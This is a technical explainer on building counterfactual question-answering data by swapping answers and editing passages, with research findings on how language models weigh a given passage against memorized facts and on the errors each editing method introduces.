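# Building counterfactual question-answering data by substituting answers and rewriting passages with a language model

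## What counterfactual question-answering data is and why it is made

Counterfactual question-answering data pairs a question with a passage altered to support a wrong answer, which serves as the label. Researchers use it to train language models to answer from the text they are given, and to test whether they do. It is a form of reading comprehension data, in which a model has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. Much of the current interest comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and a language model answers from them.

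### Two sources for one answer

A model with a passage at hand can draw its answer from two places. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, call them parametric knowledge, which training has left in the model's weights, and contextual knowledge, which arrives with the passage (most papers call the passage the context). Take the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" and this passage:

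> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, then part of the Russian Empire, and studied at the city's clandestine Flying University.

When a passage states a fact the model has already stored, the model can answer "Warsaw" either by reading the passage or by recalling the fact, and a grader marks both correct. This does more harm in training than in grading, because training reinforces whatever produced the right answer. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023) make this problem the core of their case in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, arguing that a factual dataset may end up rewarding recall because recall earns the same reward as reading.

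An easy way to measure how often recall would be enough to answer a question is to give the model the question without the passage, a set-up known as closed-book. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* with three datasets whose questions require combining several facts.

| Correct with no passage | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | QASC |
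|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 39% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 40% | 77% |

They call this knowledge leakage and expect it to grow as benchmarks enter training data. The share varies. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports shares in the mid-30s (per cent) for five models on a version of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and mostly 25–32% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The five include Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-32B, which are weaker than GPT-5, so the choice of models may explain part of the difference. Even at 25%, the source of a large part of the score is unclear. Evaluations of whole RAG systems have the same problem. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) points out that a system can get full marks for answering a question its document collection does not cover, and so appear to be grounded in the collection.

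Ordinary data can also teach a model to rely on memory instead of the passage. Many datasets use passages found by a search engine. Some of these passages do not contain the answer, but the label is still the true answer, so the model has to produce it from memory. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) trained models further on such noisy data, then gave them altered passages for questions they could already answer without a passage. PaLM 62B gave the altered passage's answer 15% of the time, and the smaller T5 XXL 37%. A cleaner training mix, which marked irrelevant passages as irrelevant and left out the noisiest dataset, raised these figures to 52% and 69% without any counterfactual examples. So part of the problem attributed to factual data comes from badly matched passages.

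### The transformation

Counterfactual data breaks the tie by making the two sources disagree. It starts from an ordinary example and changes two of its three parts:

(question, passage, answer) → (question, altered passage, substitute answer)

The question stays exactly the same. In the Curie example, if the substitute answer is Prague, the altered passage has to support Prague, and the label is "Prague". A model that still answers "Warsaw" has ignored the passage, while one that answers "Prague" has almost certainly used it. The simplest edit, string substitution, replaces every "Warsaw" with "Prague" and changes nothing else. Here, the resulting passage places Prague in the Russian Empire, to which it never belonged, and places Warsaw's Flying University in Prague.

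Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, argue that only a contradiction of this kind distinguishes following the passage from "incidental agreement" with it. The contradiction is called a knowledge conflict, and the desired behaviour, answering from the passage even when there is a conflict, is called context-faithfulness. *FIDES* (2026) adds a practical reason for the design, which is that fixing the passage in advance rules out the search step as the cause of a wrong answer.

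The effect can be considerable. In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on Natural Questions in the usual way. It answered 79.3% of test questions correctly from the original passages, but only 66.8% of the same questions from altered passages, scored against the substitute answers. Some of that drop may come from awkward edits, which make a passage harder to read regardless of what the model has memorized.

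An altered passage creates a conflict only if the model has stored a different answer. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) therefore separates known questions, which the model answers correctly without a passage, from unknown ones, and reports that most earlier evaluations did not. For an unknown question, the altered passage may even match the model's stored answer. A model that had wrongly stored Prague as Curie's birthplace would seem to follow a passage that says Prague, even if it ignored the passage. Which questions are known also varies by model. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) put 1,825 questions about events from 2020 to early 2024 to several models without a passage. GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749, so the same dataset contains nearly twice as many real conflicts for GPT-5.1.

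There are other ways to distinguish reading from recall. Liu and colleagues replace the names in both question and passage with unfamiliar ones, which cut GPT-5's closed-book score on HotpotQA from 50% to 1.4%. This prevents the model from relying on recall, but it doesn't test what a model does when the answer it recalls conflicts with the passage. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) ask the model to cite the lines that support its answer. In one test that required two supporting lines, GPT-OSS-120B answered 28% of questions correctly but got both the answer and the citation right on only 8%, so accuracy alone overstated how well it read. But a citation is weaker evidence of reading than a forced conflict, because a model can recall an answer first and then find a matching line.

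### Scoring the answers

Two standard measures compare a model's answer with the label, and both come from *SQuAD* (2016). Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the accepted answers, once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are out of the way. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the two answers as unordered collections of words, takes the share of the model's words that appear in the accepted answer (precision) and the share of the accepted answer's words that the model produced (recall), and combines them:

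F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the label is "Warsaw" and the model answers "Warsaw, Poland", exact match is 0. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67. If a question has several accepted answers, the highest score counts.

Both measures can give misleading scores on counterfactual examples. A dataset often lists several wordings of the true answer but only one of the substitute, so exact match can mark a faithful answer wrong because of its phrasing. Li and colleagues therefore accepted any output that contained more than 80% of the substitute's words. Token F1 can give credit to an unfaithful answer when the original and the substitute share words. If the original were "University of Warsaw" and the substitute "University of Prague", a model that ignored the passage and gave the original answer would still score 0.67 against the substitute.

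Neither measure shows where a wrong answer came from. For that, Longpre and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, present the altered passage, and sort the new answers into original, substitute and other. The memorization ratio is then

memorization ratio = original / (original + substitute)

Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly with the original passages. With the altered passages, it gives the original answer to 60 of the questions, the substitute to 120, and something else to 20. The ratio is 60/(60 + 120), or 33%.

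The ratio leaves out the 20 other answers, so it can be misleading. A model that gave 6 original answers, 12 substitutes and 182 nonsense answers would also score 33%. Longpre and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in models that can only copy a span from the passage. On questions these models had answered correctly before the edit, their ratio was near zero, as expected, but at least 15% of their answers were neither the original nor the substitute. Some answers counted as "other" are the original or the substitute in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". A careful evaluation reports all three counts because they give more information than the ratio.

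In their experiments, the ratio depended heavily on whether the question or its answer had appeared in the training data. A T5 model trained on Natural Questions had a ratio of 29.5% on its training questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in training. The ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5 to 50% or more for the largest, on questions that were in the training set or shared answers with it.

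### From crowd workers to language models

The method began with people editing text by hand for tasks other than question answering. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews to reverse their sentiment, and to revise pairs of sentences to change the logical relation between them. Workers had to make the new label apply, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. These three rules still describe a good altered passage. One classifier trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals but 55.7% on rewritten ones, not far above guessing, because it relied on features, such as a film's genre, that only correlated with positive or negative reviews. Each rewritten review took about five minutes and cost $0.65, and the whole study cost more than $10,000.

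Longpre and colleagues brought the idea to question answering and automated it. Their software finds answers that are names, dates or numbers and swaps each for another entity, chosen by one of several policies. In one example, it replaces Germany with Taiwan, so that the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. Li and colleagues then used a language model to propose the false answers and a program to do the string substitution. They prompted T5 XXL to play a game of writing fake answers, and it proposed "Russia" as the country where officials dissolved the Warsaw Pact (the true answer is Hungary).

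Köksal and colleagues went further and had PaLM 2-L write the whole passage. They gave it a question, collected its invented passages and answers, and kept those where the answer was wrong but the passage supported it. For a question about who wrote a list of novels by Shirley Conran, the model produced a short, fluent biography that credits them to Judy Blume. In a minimal edit, which falls between these approaches, a language model rewrites the existing passage but changes only what the substitute answer requires. *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini both to pick the substitute and to make the edit.

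Researchers still use entity swaps alongside newer methods, and few other methods take as little time and computing. In April 2026, Ju and colleagues released 99,094 examples, all made by automatic entity swaps in about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer.

### Other meanings of "counterfactual"

"Counterfactual" also describes research on reasoning about hypothetical situations. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) tests whether a model given a text in which cats are vegetarians expects them to eat cabbages rather than fish. *What If the TV Was Off?* (2023) adds a supposition to a question about a picture so that the answer changes from yes to no or from no to yes. In both cases, the wording makes clear that the situation is hypothetical. The altered Curie passage states as fact, with no "if" or "suppose", that she was born in Prague, so a model that learned in training that she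 was born in Warsaw must rely on either the passage or what it learned.

A third usage keeps real passages and changes the question. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) changes a question about the captain of the Richmond Football Club to ask who captained the team in 1994, so that it fits another passage that the search step returned. The new answer is true, so a model could still give it from memory without using the passage.

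### What the data is for

Developers add counterfactual examples to fine-tuning data so that a model can't rely on recalling memorized answers. Longpre and colleagues found that this brought the memorization ratio close to zero. Counterfactual examples are also used to test how a finished model responds when a passage conflicts with what it remembers. Lai and Huang gave GPT-5.1 false passages and told it to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct when the two conflicted. It adopted the planted answer 42.7% of the time for events from before the end of its training data, and 92.0% of the time for later events, about which it had little to recall.

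Lai and Huang count it as an error when a model adopts the substituted answer from the passage. Most training sets would label the same answer correct. Shaier and colleagues also consider it correct, arguing that facts change and a model should therefore trust a relevant passage over what it learned in training. The method of building the pairs is much the same either way, but anyone using them has to decide which answer to count as correct.

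The work runs in this order:

1. Choose questions whose answers the model has probably stored, and a wrong answer for each.
2. Edit the passage to support the wrong answer, or write or find another passage that does.
3. Check that the passage supports the substitute and no longer supports the original.
4. Train on the pairs, by fine-tuning or with preferences and rewards.
5. Test on pairs kept out of training, and look for side effects.

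Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones. If a later sentence in the altered Curie passage still gives Warsaw as her birthplace, a model that notices this can be marked wrong for not answering "Prague".

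## Choosing the questions and the wrong answers

A question suits a counterfactual example if it has a single short answer and a passage that supports that answer, and if the target model can already answer it without the passage. Researchers usually start with an existing dataset, discard the questions that fail any of these conditions, and pick a wrong answer for each remaining question.

### Short answers that the passage supports

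The answer has to be short so that it can be found in the passage and replaced. An explanation such as "because the plates move apart" also has no obvious substitute. Longpre and colleagues use a named-entity recognizer, a program that labels names and numbers in text, to select answers that are people, dates, numbers, organizations or locations. Kehelella and Dutta use the same five types but have GPT-4o-mini assign them. Both discard questions with any other type of answer, which removes a large share of the questions.

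The passage also has to entail the answer, meaning that it logically supports it. Containing the right words is not enough. Suppose a search for Curie's birthplace returns this sentence:

> In 1891 Marie Curie left Warsaw to study in Paris.

A sentence may mention Warsaw without saying where a woman was born. If an edit replaces Warsaw with Vilnius and the label gives Vilnius as her birthplace, the example trains the model to pick a place name that appears nearby in the text.

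Li and colleagues found that matching the answer string let many such passages through in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with passages from a search engine. They added one filter that counts the words a passage shares with the question and another that uses a trained entailment model. They measured the effect on a training mix without counterfactual examples. After training on data filtered by plain string matching, PaLM 62B followed altered passages 20% of the time, compared with 33% with the stricter filters. T5 XXL rose only from 51% to 54%.

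A passage about the wrong subject causes a similar problem. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) tests whether appending text to a document makes models follow the document, and it includes a control in which the passage is about a different entity from the question. Models adopted the passage's answer in 34–68% of these cases, compared with 59–90% when the question and passage matched.

### Finding out what the model knows

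If a model doesn't know the answer to a question, it has no remembered answer for the altered passage to contradict. In the same experiments, models accepted what the passage said at or near 100% of the time on subjects about which they had no prior belief, even without appended text. Such questions inflate test scores. They do less harm in training, but editing their passages is wasted effort, because the model would have had to read the original passage anyway.

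Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) show in *Memory vs. Context?* that a model can appear to follow the prompt when it simply doesn't know the true answer. They gave 31 models a one-sentence falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same fact. On questions about who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true answer, as if they always followed the prompt. But without the false sentence, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0% of the time. On capitals and official languages, models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the facts, so the false sentence usually contradicted something they knew.

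Longpre and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly when given the original passage. This shows that the model can find the answer in the passage, but not that it had stored the answer. Closed-book probing, which asks the question without the passage, tests this more directly, but a language model usually produces some answer whether or not it has stored one, and a guess can be right.

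To reduce guessing, Li and colleagues put a few sample questions and answers before the real question. Sample questions that the model reliably gets right come with their correct answers, and those it usually gets wrong come with "I don't know" or a question mark. The prompts for PaLM also open with the instruction "Only answer the questions you know the answer to". A program then cuts off anything the model writes after its answer and records every form of refusal as "unsure". For their test of altered passages, they kept only questions that all five of their models (two versions of T5 and three of PaLM) answered correctly, which they call head questions. This selection allows a fair comparison between models but limits the test to well-known facts.

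*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) probes models differently. It starts from questions for which sources give two or more conflicting answers, shows the model one answer at a time, and asks whether it is correct, yes or no. Because models tend to agree with whatever a prompt suggests, it repeats this in several wordings and keeps the question only if the model accepts one answer and rejects the other every time. From a pool of about 13,700 questions, this left 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B, 4,250 for Qwen2.5-14B, 7,250 for GPT-5.2 and only 177 for OLMo2-7B. The larger Qwen model probably hasn't learned fewer facts than the smaller one, so these counts seem to reflect how consistently a model answers yes-or-no questions as well as which facts it has learned.

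Even a strict probe's results may not carry over to another format. Sun and colleagues later turned the surviving questions into multiple choice and told the models to answer from their own beliefs. Mistral-7B chose the answer it had consistently endorsed only 62.6% of the time, even though the accompanying passage supported that answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording had an even larger effect. After the false sentence about a capital, Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 0.0% of the time when the prompt continued "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and 95.0% of the time when it continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". It therefore seems sensible to probe with the exact wording that the finished dataset will use.

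The probe has to be repeated for each model, and choosing questions about well-known things is an unreliable substitute. Fouilhé and colleagues tested part of the link between fame and knowledge by checking whether models stick to the memorized capital more often for countries that people write about more. The relationship held in 17 of the 31 models and disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that the word counts they used are a poor match for Qwen's training data. A simpler explanation may be that those two models gave the memorized capital only 0.0% and 2.1% of the time in the standard question format, which leaves almost no variation for frequency to explain.

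### Questions with more than one right answer

"Warsaw", "Poland" and "the Russian Empire" are all defensible answers to "Where was Marie Curie born?" A model that answers "Poland" may fail the closed-book probe even though its answer is correct. If "Poland" then becomes the substitute answer, the label is true and the model can give it from memory. Asking for the city of birth avoids both problems.

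Answers that change over time are harder to deal with. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) uses the question "When was the last time the Bills won their division?", with a passage that gives 1995. The Buffalo Bills have won it since, so a model with newer training data may give a different answer from the original passage before anyone has edited it. The dataset would count this as a factual example, although it is a knowledge conflict with the labels reversed. A substitute can also become true later. Fouilhé and colleagues mention that Argentina were the men's football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. If a dataset built in 2025 used "Spain" as the wrong answer to a question about the current champions, that answer is now correct.

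Two resources help to find such questions. AmbigQA lists the valid answers to different readings of a question from Natural Questions, and SituatedQA lists answers that hold at different times. Builders who want clean conflicts can use these datasets to exclude questions, while Chen and colleagues use them as a source of realistic alternative answers. Builders also need to filter out substitutes that happen to be correct. Fouilhé and colleagues, for instance, drop any capital that is also a correct answer for the country in question.

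### Drawing the wrong answer from a list

The easiest way to get a substitute answer is to pick one from a list of entities. Longpre and colleagues define four policies for this and illustrate them with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose passage describes gates guarded by Saint Peter. Two of the policies use Wikidata, a public database of people, places and other entities.

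| Policy | Source of the replacement | Replacement for "Saint Peter" | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | Answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |
| Popularity | Wikidata entity of the same type, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
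| Alias | Another Wikidata name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| No change | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

The percentages come from human grading of 80 to 100 Natural Questions examples per policy. For fluency, the grader judged whether the replacement was grammatical in context. For correctness, the grader read the question and the altered passage and highlighted the answer. The example passed if the highlighted words were the substitute.

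Untouched passages failed the correctness test 9% of the time and passages with corpus swaps failed it 18% of the time, so the swaps account for about 9 points. They reduced fluency more, by 14 points. Popularity swaps did better on both correctness and fluency, possibly because the experiments used them only for people, and one person's name fits almost anywhere another's does. Each row has so few examples that a difference of two or three points means little.

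Corpus swaps are the usual choice for training data. Popularity swaps keep the type fixed while varying how well known the substitute is. Type swaps deliberately produce nonsense to test whether a model detects it. Alias swaps use another name for the same entity, such as Simon Peter and Saint Peter, so they create no conflict and act as a control for the effect of the edit itself. On questions it had answered correctly before the alias swap, a T5 model gave something other than either name at least 15% of the time. In a sample of 40 of those answers, 40% were the right entity in another wording.

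A substitute answer can be implausible even when it has the same entity type as the original. Chen and colleagues report that a same-type swap made the song title "Heartbreak Hotel" the answer to a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. Such errors can occur because the entity recognizer's categories are coarse and its labels can be wrong. Ju and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which their software puts a city outside the United States into "born in [City], Illinois". Both entities are cities and the sentence is grammatical, but the passage now contradicts common knowledge about geography, which isn't the subject of the question. Longpre and colleagues suggest using finer types. Sorting the list into categories such as "US city" and "European capital" would prevent the Illinois error, though someone has to decide how fine the categories should be for each question.

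### Asking a language model for the wrong answer

A language model can take the question into account when it chooses a substitute. Li and colleagues prompt T5 XXL with a fake-answer game as part of a fine-tuning method they call KAFT (knowledge-aware fine-tuning). The prompt gives nine examples, each with a question, its real answer and a fake one. One replaces Germany with Somalia as a country the United States fought in the First World War. Another replaces Jeff Bezos with Richard D. Fairbank as the head of Amazon. The prompt ends with a new question and its real answer, and the model writes a fake answer.

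They then reject any output that is too long or overlaps heavily with the original answer. Long outputs often run past the answer into other text and would fit badly into the passage. Overlap is a problem because "Warsaw, Poland" is not a different answer from "Warsaw", and because token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Li and colleagues also made sure that the prompts used to generate the training and test data shared no entities, so that a frequently generated fake answer could not leak from one set to the other.

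The worked examples probably affect how plausible the results are, so a builder who wants close substitutes should choose examples that use them. Fairbank is a believable head of Amazon because he was the chief executive of a large American company. Somalia is a much less believable enemy in 1917.

A model asked for a believable wrong answer may propose the answer it would give without the passage. Li and colleagues compared the substitutes for TriviaQA training questions with their models' closed-book answers before any fine-tuning. The two matched in 6.6% of cases for T5 XXL, which proposed the substitutes, and in 0.6% for the much larger PaLM 540B. Training on the matching examples rewards recall. Removing them takes almost no extra work, because the closed-book answers have already been collected for the comparison.

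Kehelella and Dutta first use GPT-4o-mini to sort the original answer into one of the five entity types or "other", and they drop the question if the answer is "other". In a second prompt, they ask for one alternative of the same type that is close to the original, "similar in scale, category, or context", but clearly different. They also list the alternatives the model has already proposed and tell it not to repeat them. Without such a list, a model asked several times for a city like Warsaw may well keep answering "Kraków". They then use a third prompt to make the edit. Their ablations vary a later checking step but not the choice of substitute, so the ablations don't show whether close substitutes work better than random ones.

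Another option is to use an invented name as the wrong answer. A made-up town can't turn out to be Curie's real birthplace, and no model has stored anything about it. But unfamiliar names make a text harder to work with. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces familiar entities in documents with fictitious ones and tests how well models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B, reason about the documents. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share rose to 100%. A counterfactual example usually replaces only one entity, so an invented name would appear among familiar ones, as in the partly replaced documents. Some of a model's errors may then come from the strange name and have nothing to do with memorization.

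### How plausible the wrong answer should be

Longpre and colleagues tested plausibility in two ways. In the first, they sorted the people in Wikidata into five equal groups by monthly page views. For each question whose answer was a person, they made five versions, each with a substitute from a different group. The more popular the substitute was relative to the original, the more often the model gave it. With obscure substitutes, the model more often gave the original answer or something else. This held for questions from the training data and for new questions whose answers had appeared there. For new questions with new answers, popularity made little difference.

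The second test used type swaps. When the original answer was a name, the model gave the substitute fairly often, especially if the substitute was another kind of name. When the original was a date or a number, the model tended to keep it. This tendency was strongest when text replaced a number, as when a passage gives "the United Nations" as the year of an event. In those cases the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time, though that figure appears to be a memorization ratio, which ignores answers other than the original and the substitute. In a sample of 40 of these other answers from the type-swap tests, 65% were inventions found nowhere in the passage. As with popularity, the effect of answer type mostly disappeared for new questions with new answers.

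Longpre and colleagues point out that a model may have good reason to doubt a nonsensical passage. Type swaps are therefore a poor test of context-faithfulness, since a low score could mean either that the model ignored the passage or that it used the passage but rejected it as absurd. If type swaps were used as training data, the model would have to accept the absurd answer to match the label.

These results come from T5 models fine-tuned on one dataset in 2021, and newer findings are less consistent. Sun and colleagues compared two kinds of passage that contradict what a model learned in training. The plausible passages were existing texts that support another documented answer, and the implausible ones were GPT-4o rewrites with claims like a dance party having caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The models answered multiple-choice questions under instructions either to use only the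 passage or to ignore it.

| Correct answers | Use only the passage: plausible | Use only the passage: implausible | Ignore the passage: plausible | Ignore the passage: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 38.2% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9% | 55.1% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0% | 4.8% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 42.6% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2% | 41.6% | 25.7% | 48.4% |

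When told to ignore the passage, every model did better if the passage was implausible. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, keeping to its own answer 71.8% of the time against implausible passages and 33.7% against plausible ones. When the models were told to use only the passage, which is what counterfactual training asks for, the results varied. Implausible passages lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by almost 29 points but raised the scores of Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B. OLMo2-13B's results are hard to interpret under this instruction, because it scored only 25.9% even when the passage agreed with its own answer. The two kinds of passage also had different writers, so wording may explain some of the gap. The experiment did not test replacing a number with a name, so it doesn't show whether the 83% result holds for models other than T5.

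Chen and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the substitute answer. Their system, also based on T5, reads 100 retrieved passages at once, and they altered every passage that contained the original answer. On 448 questions from AmbigQA, the model gave the substitute about equally often whether it was a random answer of the same type (65%) or a valid alternative answer (63%). On the SituatedQA questions, it gave random substitutes 40% of the time and answers from another period 58% of the time. It also kept the original answer more often when the substitute came from another period (15% against 5%), so fewer of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute. But there were at most 55 SituatedQA questions, too few for these figures to be reliable.

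In the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained a small separate classifier to recognize when retrieved passages conflict, so that the system could decline to answer. Its accuracy averaged 67.4% over four test sets when it was trained on about 5,000 pairs built from AmbigQA, compared with 51.1% when it was trained on 36,000 pairs built with random substitutes. The version trained on random substitutes was nearly perfect on conflicts made the same way but got only 13.6% right on those from AmbigQA. The AmbigQA pairs also used newly retrieved passages instead of edited ones, so the difference can't be attributed to the realistic answers alone. Recognizing a conflict is also a different task from answering according to the passage. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of a training set made only from random swaps.

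A more practical argument for plausible substitutes is that they leave less of the passage to repair. If the substitute in the Curie passage is Vilnius, the mention of the Russian Empire can stay, because Vilnius also belonged to it at the time. Only the Flying University is out of place, though a secret university under Russian rule is believable there. If the substitute is Lisbon, both references have to go, because Lisbon was the capital of an independent Portugal, where students had no need to hide from Russian authorities.

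## Editing the passage to support the wrong answer

Once a question has a substitute answer, the passage has to change to support it. String substitution needs no language model and gives the builder exact control over the edit. A language model can also repair the surrounding text, but it may make changes nobody asked for.

### String substitution, step by step

Ju and colleagues describe a complete version of the procedure. They began with 174,640 questions from the training sets of SQuAD and TriviaQA, and cut the longest TriviaQA passages down to a 1,600-character window around the answer. Their program then works as follows:

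1. Build a bank of replacements. A named-entity recognizer reads 19,035 SQuAD passages and lists the people, organizations, places, dates, numbers, events and national or religious groups it finds. The bank has 76,953 entries.
2. Match the answer to an entity in its passage. The program looks for an entity identical to the answer, ignoring capitals. Failing that, it accepts an entity that contains the answer or forms part of it, as long as they share at least three characters. Its last resort is an entity that overlaps with at least half of the answer's characters in the text.
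3. Draw a replacement of the same type at random. The replacement must be between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the matched entity. After five unsuitable draws, the program gives up on the question.
4. Replace every occurrence of the matched entity, ignoring capitals, and use the replacement as the label.
5. Discard the example if the replacement already appeared in the original passage, if the original entity occurred more than ten times, or if the altered passage is shorter than 50 characters.

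The length limits are loose. A replacement for "Warsaw", which has six letters, can have 2 to 18 characters, so Lisbon and Vilnius both qualify. "Kiyomori", the name of a twelfth-century Japanese warlord, is just long enough to replace "Saint Bernadette Soubirous", and in one published example the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori in 1858. The rule against replacements that already appear in the passage matters more. If the Curie passage also described a journey from Warsaw to Vilnius, replacing Warsaw with Vilnius would make her journey start and end in the same city.

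The program produced 99,094 examples, or 56.7% of the questions it started with. Of the 75,546 failures, 64.0% had an answer that matched no named entity, usually because it was a description or a common noun. Another 17.6% had no passage, and 16.0% had no suitable replacement in the bank. The program records this last reason whenever five draws in a row fail the length test. The bank has more than 1,400 entities of every type, so allowing more draws would probably recover many of these 12,064 questions. The yield also depends on the source. *DisentQA*, by Neeman and colleagues, applied the earlier procedure of Longpre and colleagues to Natural Questions and got 30,653 counterfactual training examples from 85,540 ordinary ones, or 36%.

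Some of the errors are easy to spot. One question asks which city the actor David Soul comes from. After Chicago is replaced with Amritsar, a city in India, the passage says he was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and calls the Chicago White Sox "the Amritsar White Sox". Another of Ju and colleagues' examples asks which island group uses the rufiyaa. The label is "Sri Lanka", but the excerpt from the altered passage still names the Maldives. This may be a slip in the write-up, but the matching step can cause the same error, because the program replaces the entity it matched to the answer, and the two aren't always identical. If it matched "Maldives" to "Republic of Maldives", it would replace the longer name and leave "Maldives" elsewhere in the passage. Their automatic audit found no faults in 200 examples, but it didn't test whether the passages made sense.

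### What string substitution leaves behind

Suppose the question is "Who was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes?" and the passage reads:

> Marie Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. Curie shared the first, in 1903, with her husband and Henri Becquerel.

Linus Pauling is a good substitute, because he later won two Nobel Prizes himself. String substitution gives:

> Linus Pauling was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. Curie shared the first, in 1903, with her husband and Henri Becquerel.

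The program missed "Curie" because it searched for the full name. Surnames, abbreviations and nicknames all remain for this reason, and they do the most harm because a model can still find the original answer in the passage. "Her husband" also still refers to a woman, and Ju and colleagues acknowledge that their program doesn't update pronouns. The date is wrong too, since Pauling was two years old at the time.

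Substituting numbers can also make a passage ungrammatical. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the question is how many farmers there are in the United States, and the edit replaces "3.2 million" with "1000 sq metres". The edited passage then refers to "1000 sq metres farmers" and 757,900 agricultural workers. The model answered 757,900. They score this as neither the original nor the substitute answer, but it is a sensible choice because the other number in the sentence makes no sense.

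Other facts in a passage may be true only of the original answer. Neeman and colleagues show an altered passage in which Brazil borders seven countries, from Poland to Belarus. The question asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania, so the passage needs the list of neighbours to support "Brazil", and no edit can make it plausible. A better substitute would be a country in the region that isn't already on the list, such as Bulgaria, which does border Romania.

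A dependent fact can also reveal the original answer. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) illustrates knowledge conflicts with a passage from Neeman and colleagues' dataset. The question asks how many chromosomes a human diploid cell has, and the edit replaces 46 with 2. The passage still describes one set of 23 chromosomes from each parent, then says that together they provide "a full complement of 2 chromosomes". When this example appeared in a forum post, readers took it for a mistake, and one pointed out that the passage contradicts itself. The reply was that anyone who reads the whole passage can tell that it gives 2 as the answer. The wording does give 2, but a model that adds 23 and 23 has also used the passage, and the scoring would treat its answer, 46, as recall.

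String substitution can damage names that merely contain the answer, as it did with the White Sox. In another passage from the same dataset, the Thirteen Colonies become "the 205 Colonies". The worst case among Longpre and colleagues' examples involves a question about what lies east of the Jordan River. The answer, the country Jordan, was replaced with "His Airness", a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan, probably because the software confused him with the country. The passage then describes "The His Airness River" and no longer names the Jordan River, so even a perfect reader has no reason to connect it to the question.

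### Asking a language model for a minimal edit

A language model can recognize that "Curie" and "her" refer to the same person, so it can fix many of these errors if prompted to. Kehelella and Dutta print the prompts they gave GPT-4o-mini. They don't explain each instruction, but most have a clear purpose.

| Instruction to the model | Problem it should prevent |
|---|---|
| The passage is for reading-comprehension training data | The model refuses to write a falsehood, or corrects it |
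| Here are the question, the passage and both answers | The new passage mentions the substitute without answering the question |
| Change as little as possible | The model writes a new passage |
| The result must support the substitute unambiguously | Both answers remain possible |
| Replace the original answer where it occurs | The original answer survives in a later sentence |
| Also replace words that depend on it grammatically | "Her husband" follows a man's name |
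| Keep the rest exactly as it was | The model tidies, shortens or embellishes the text |
| Add no commentary | The passage ends with a note that the true answer is Warsaw |
| Return a short account of the changes and the full passage in separate fields | Remarks get mixed into the passage, or the model returns only an excerpt |

The last instruction also makes the model describe its changes before it writes the passage, which may help it plan them. A builder can read these descriptions to find edits that went wrong, but comparing the two passages word by word is a more reliable way to find unrequested changes.

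The prompt is weak on facts that depend on the original answer. It covers words that depend on the answer *grammatically*, which excludes the two 23s in the chromosome passage. The model has to change them for the passage to support 2 unambiguously, but that conflicts with the instruction to keep everything else exactly the same. The prompt doesn't specify which instruction takes priority, so the model may change such facts in one passage and leave them in the next. A builder who wants them changed should make this explicit, for example by telling the model to change any statement from which a reader could work out the original answer.

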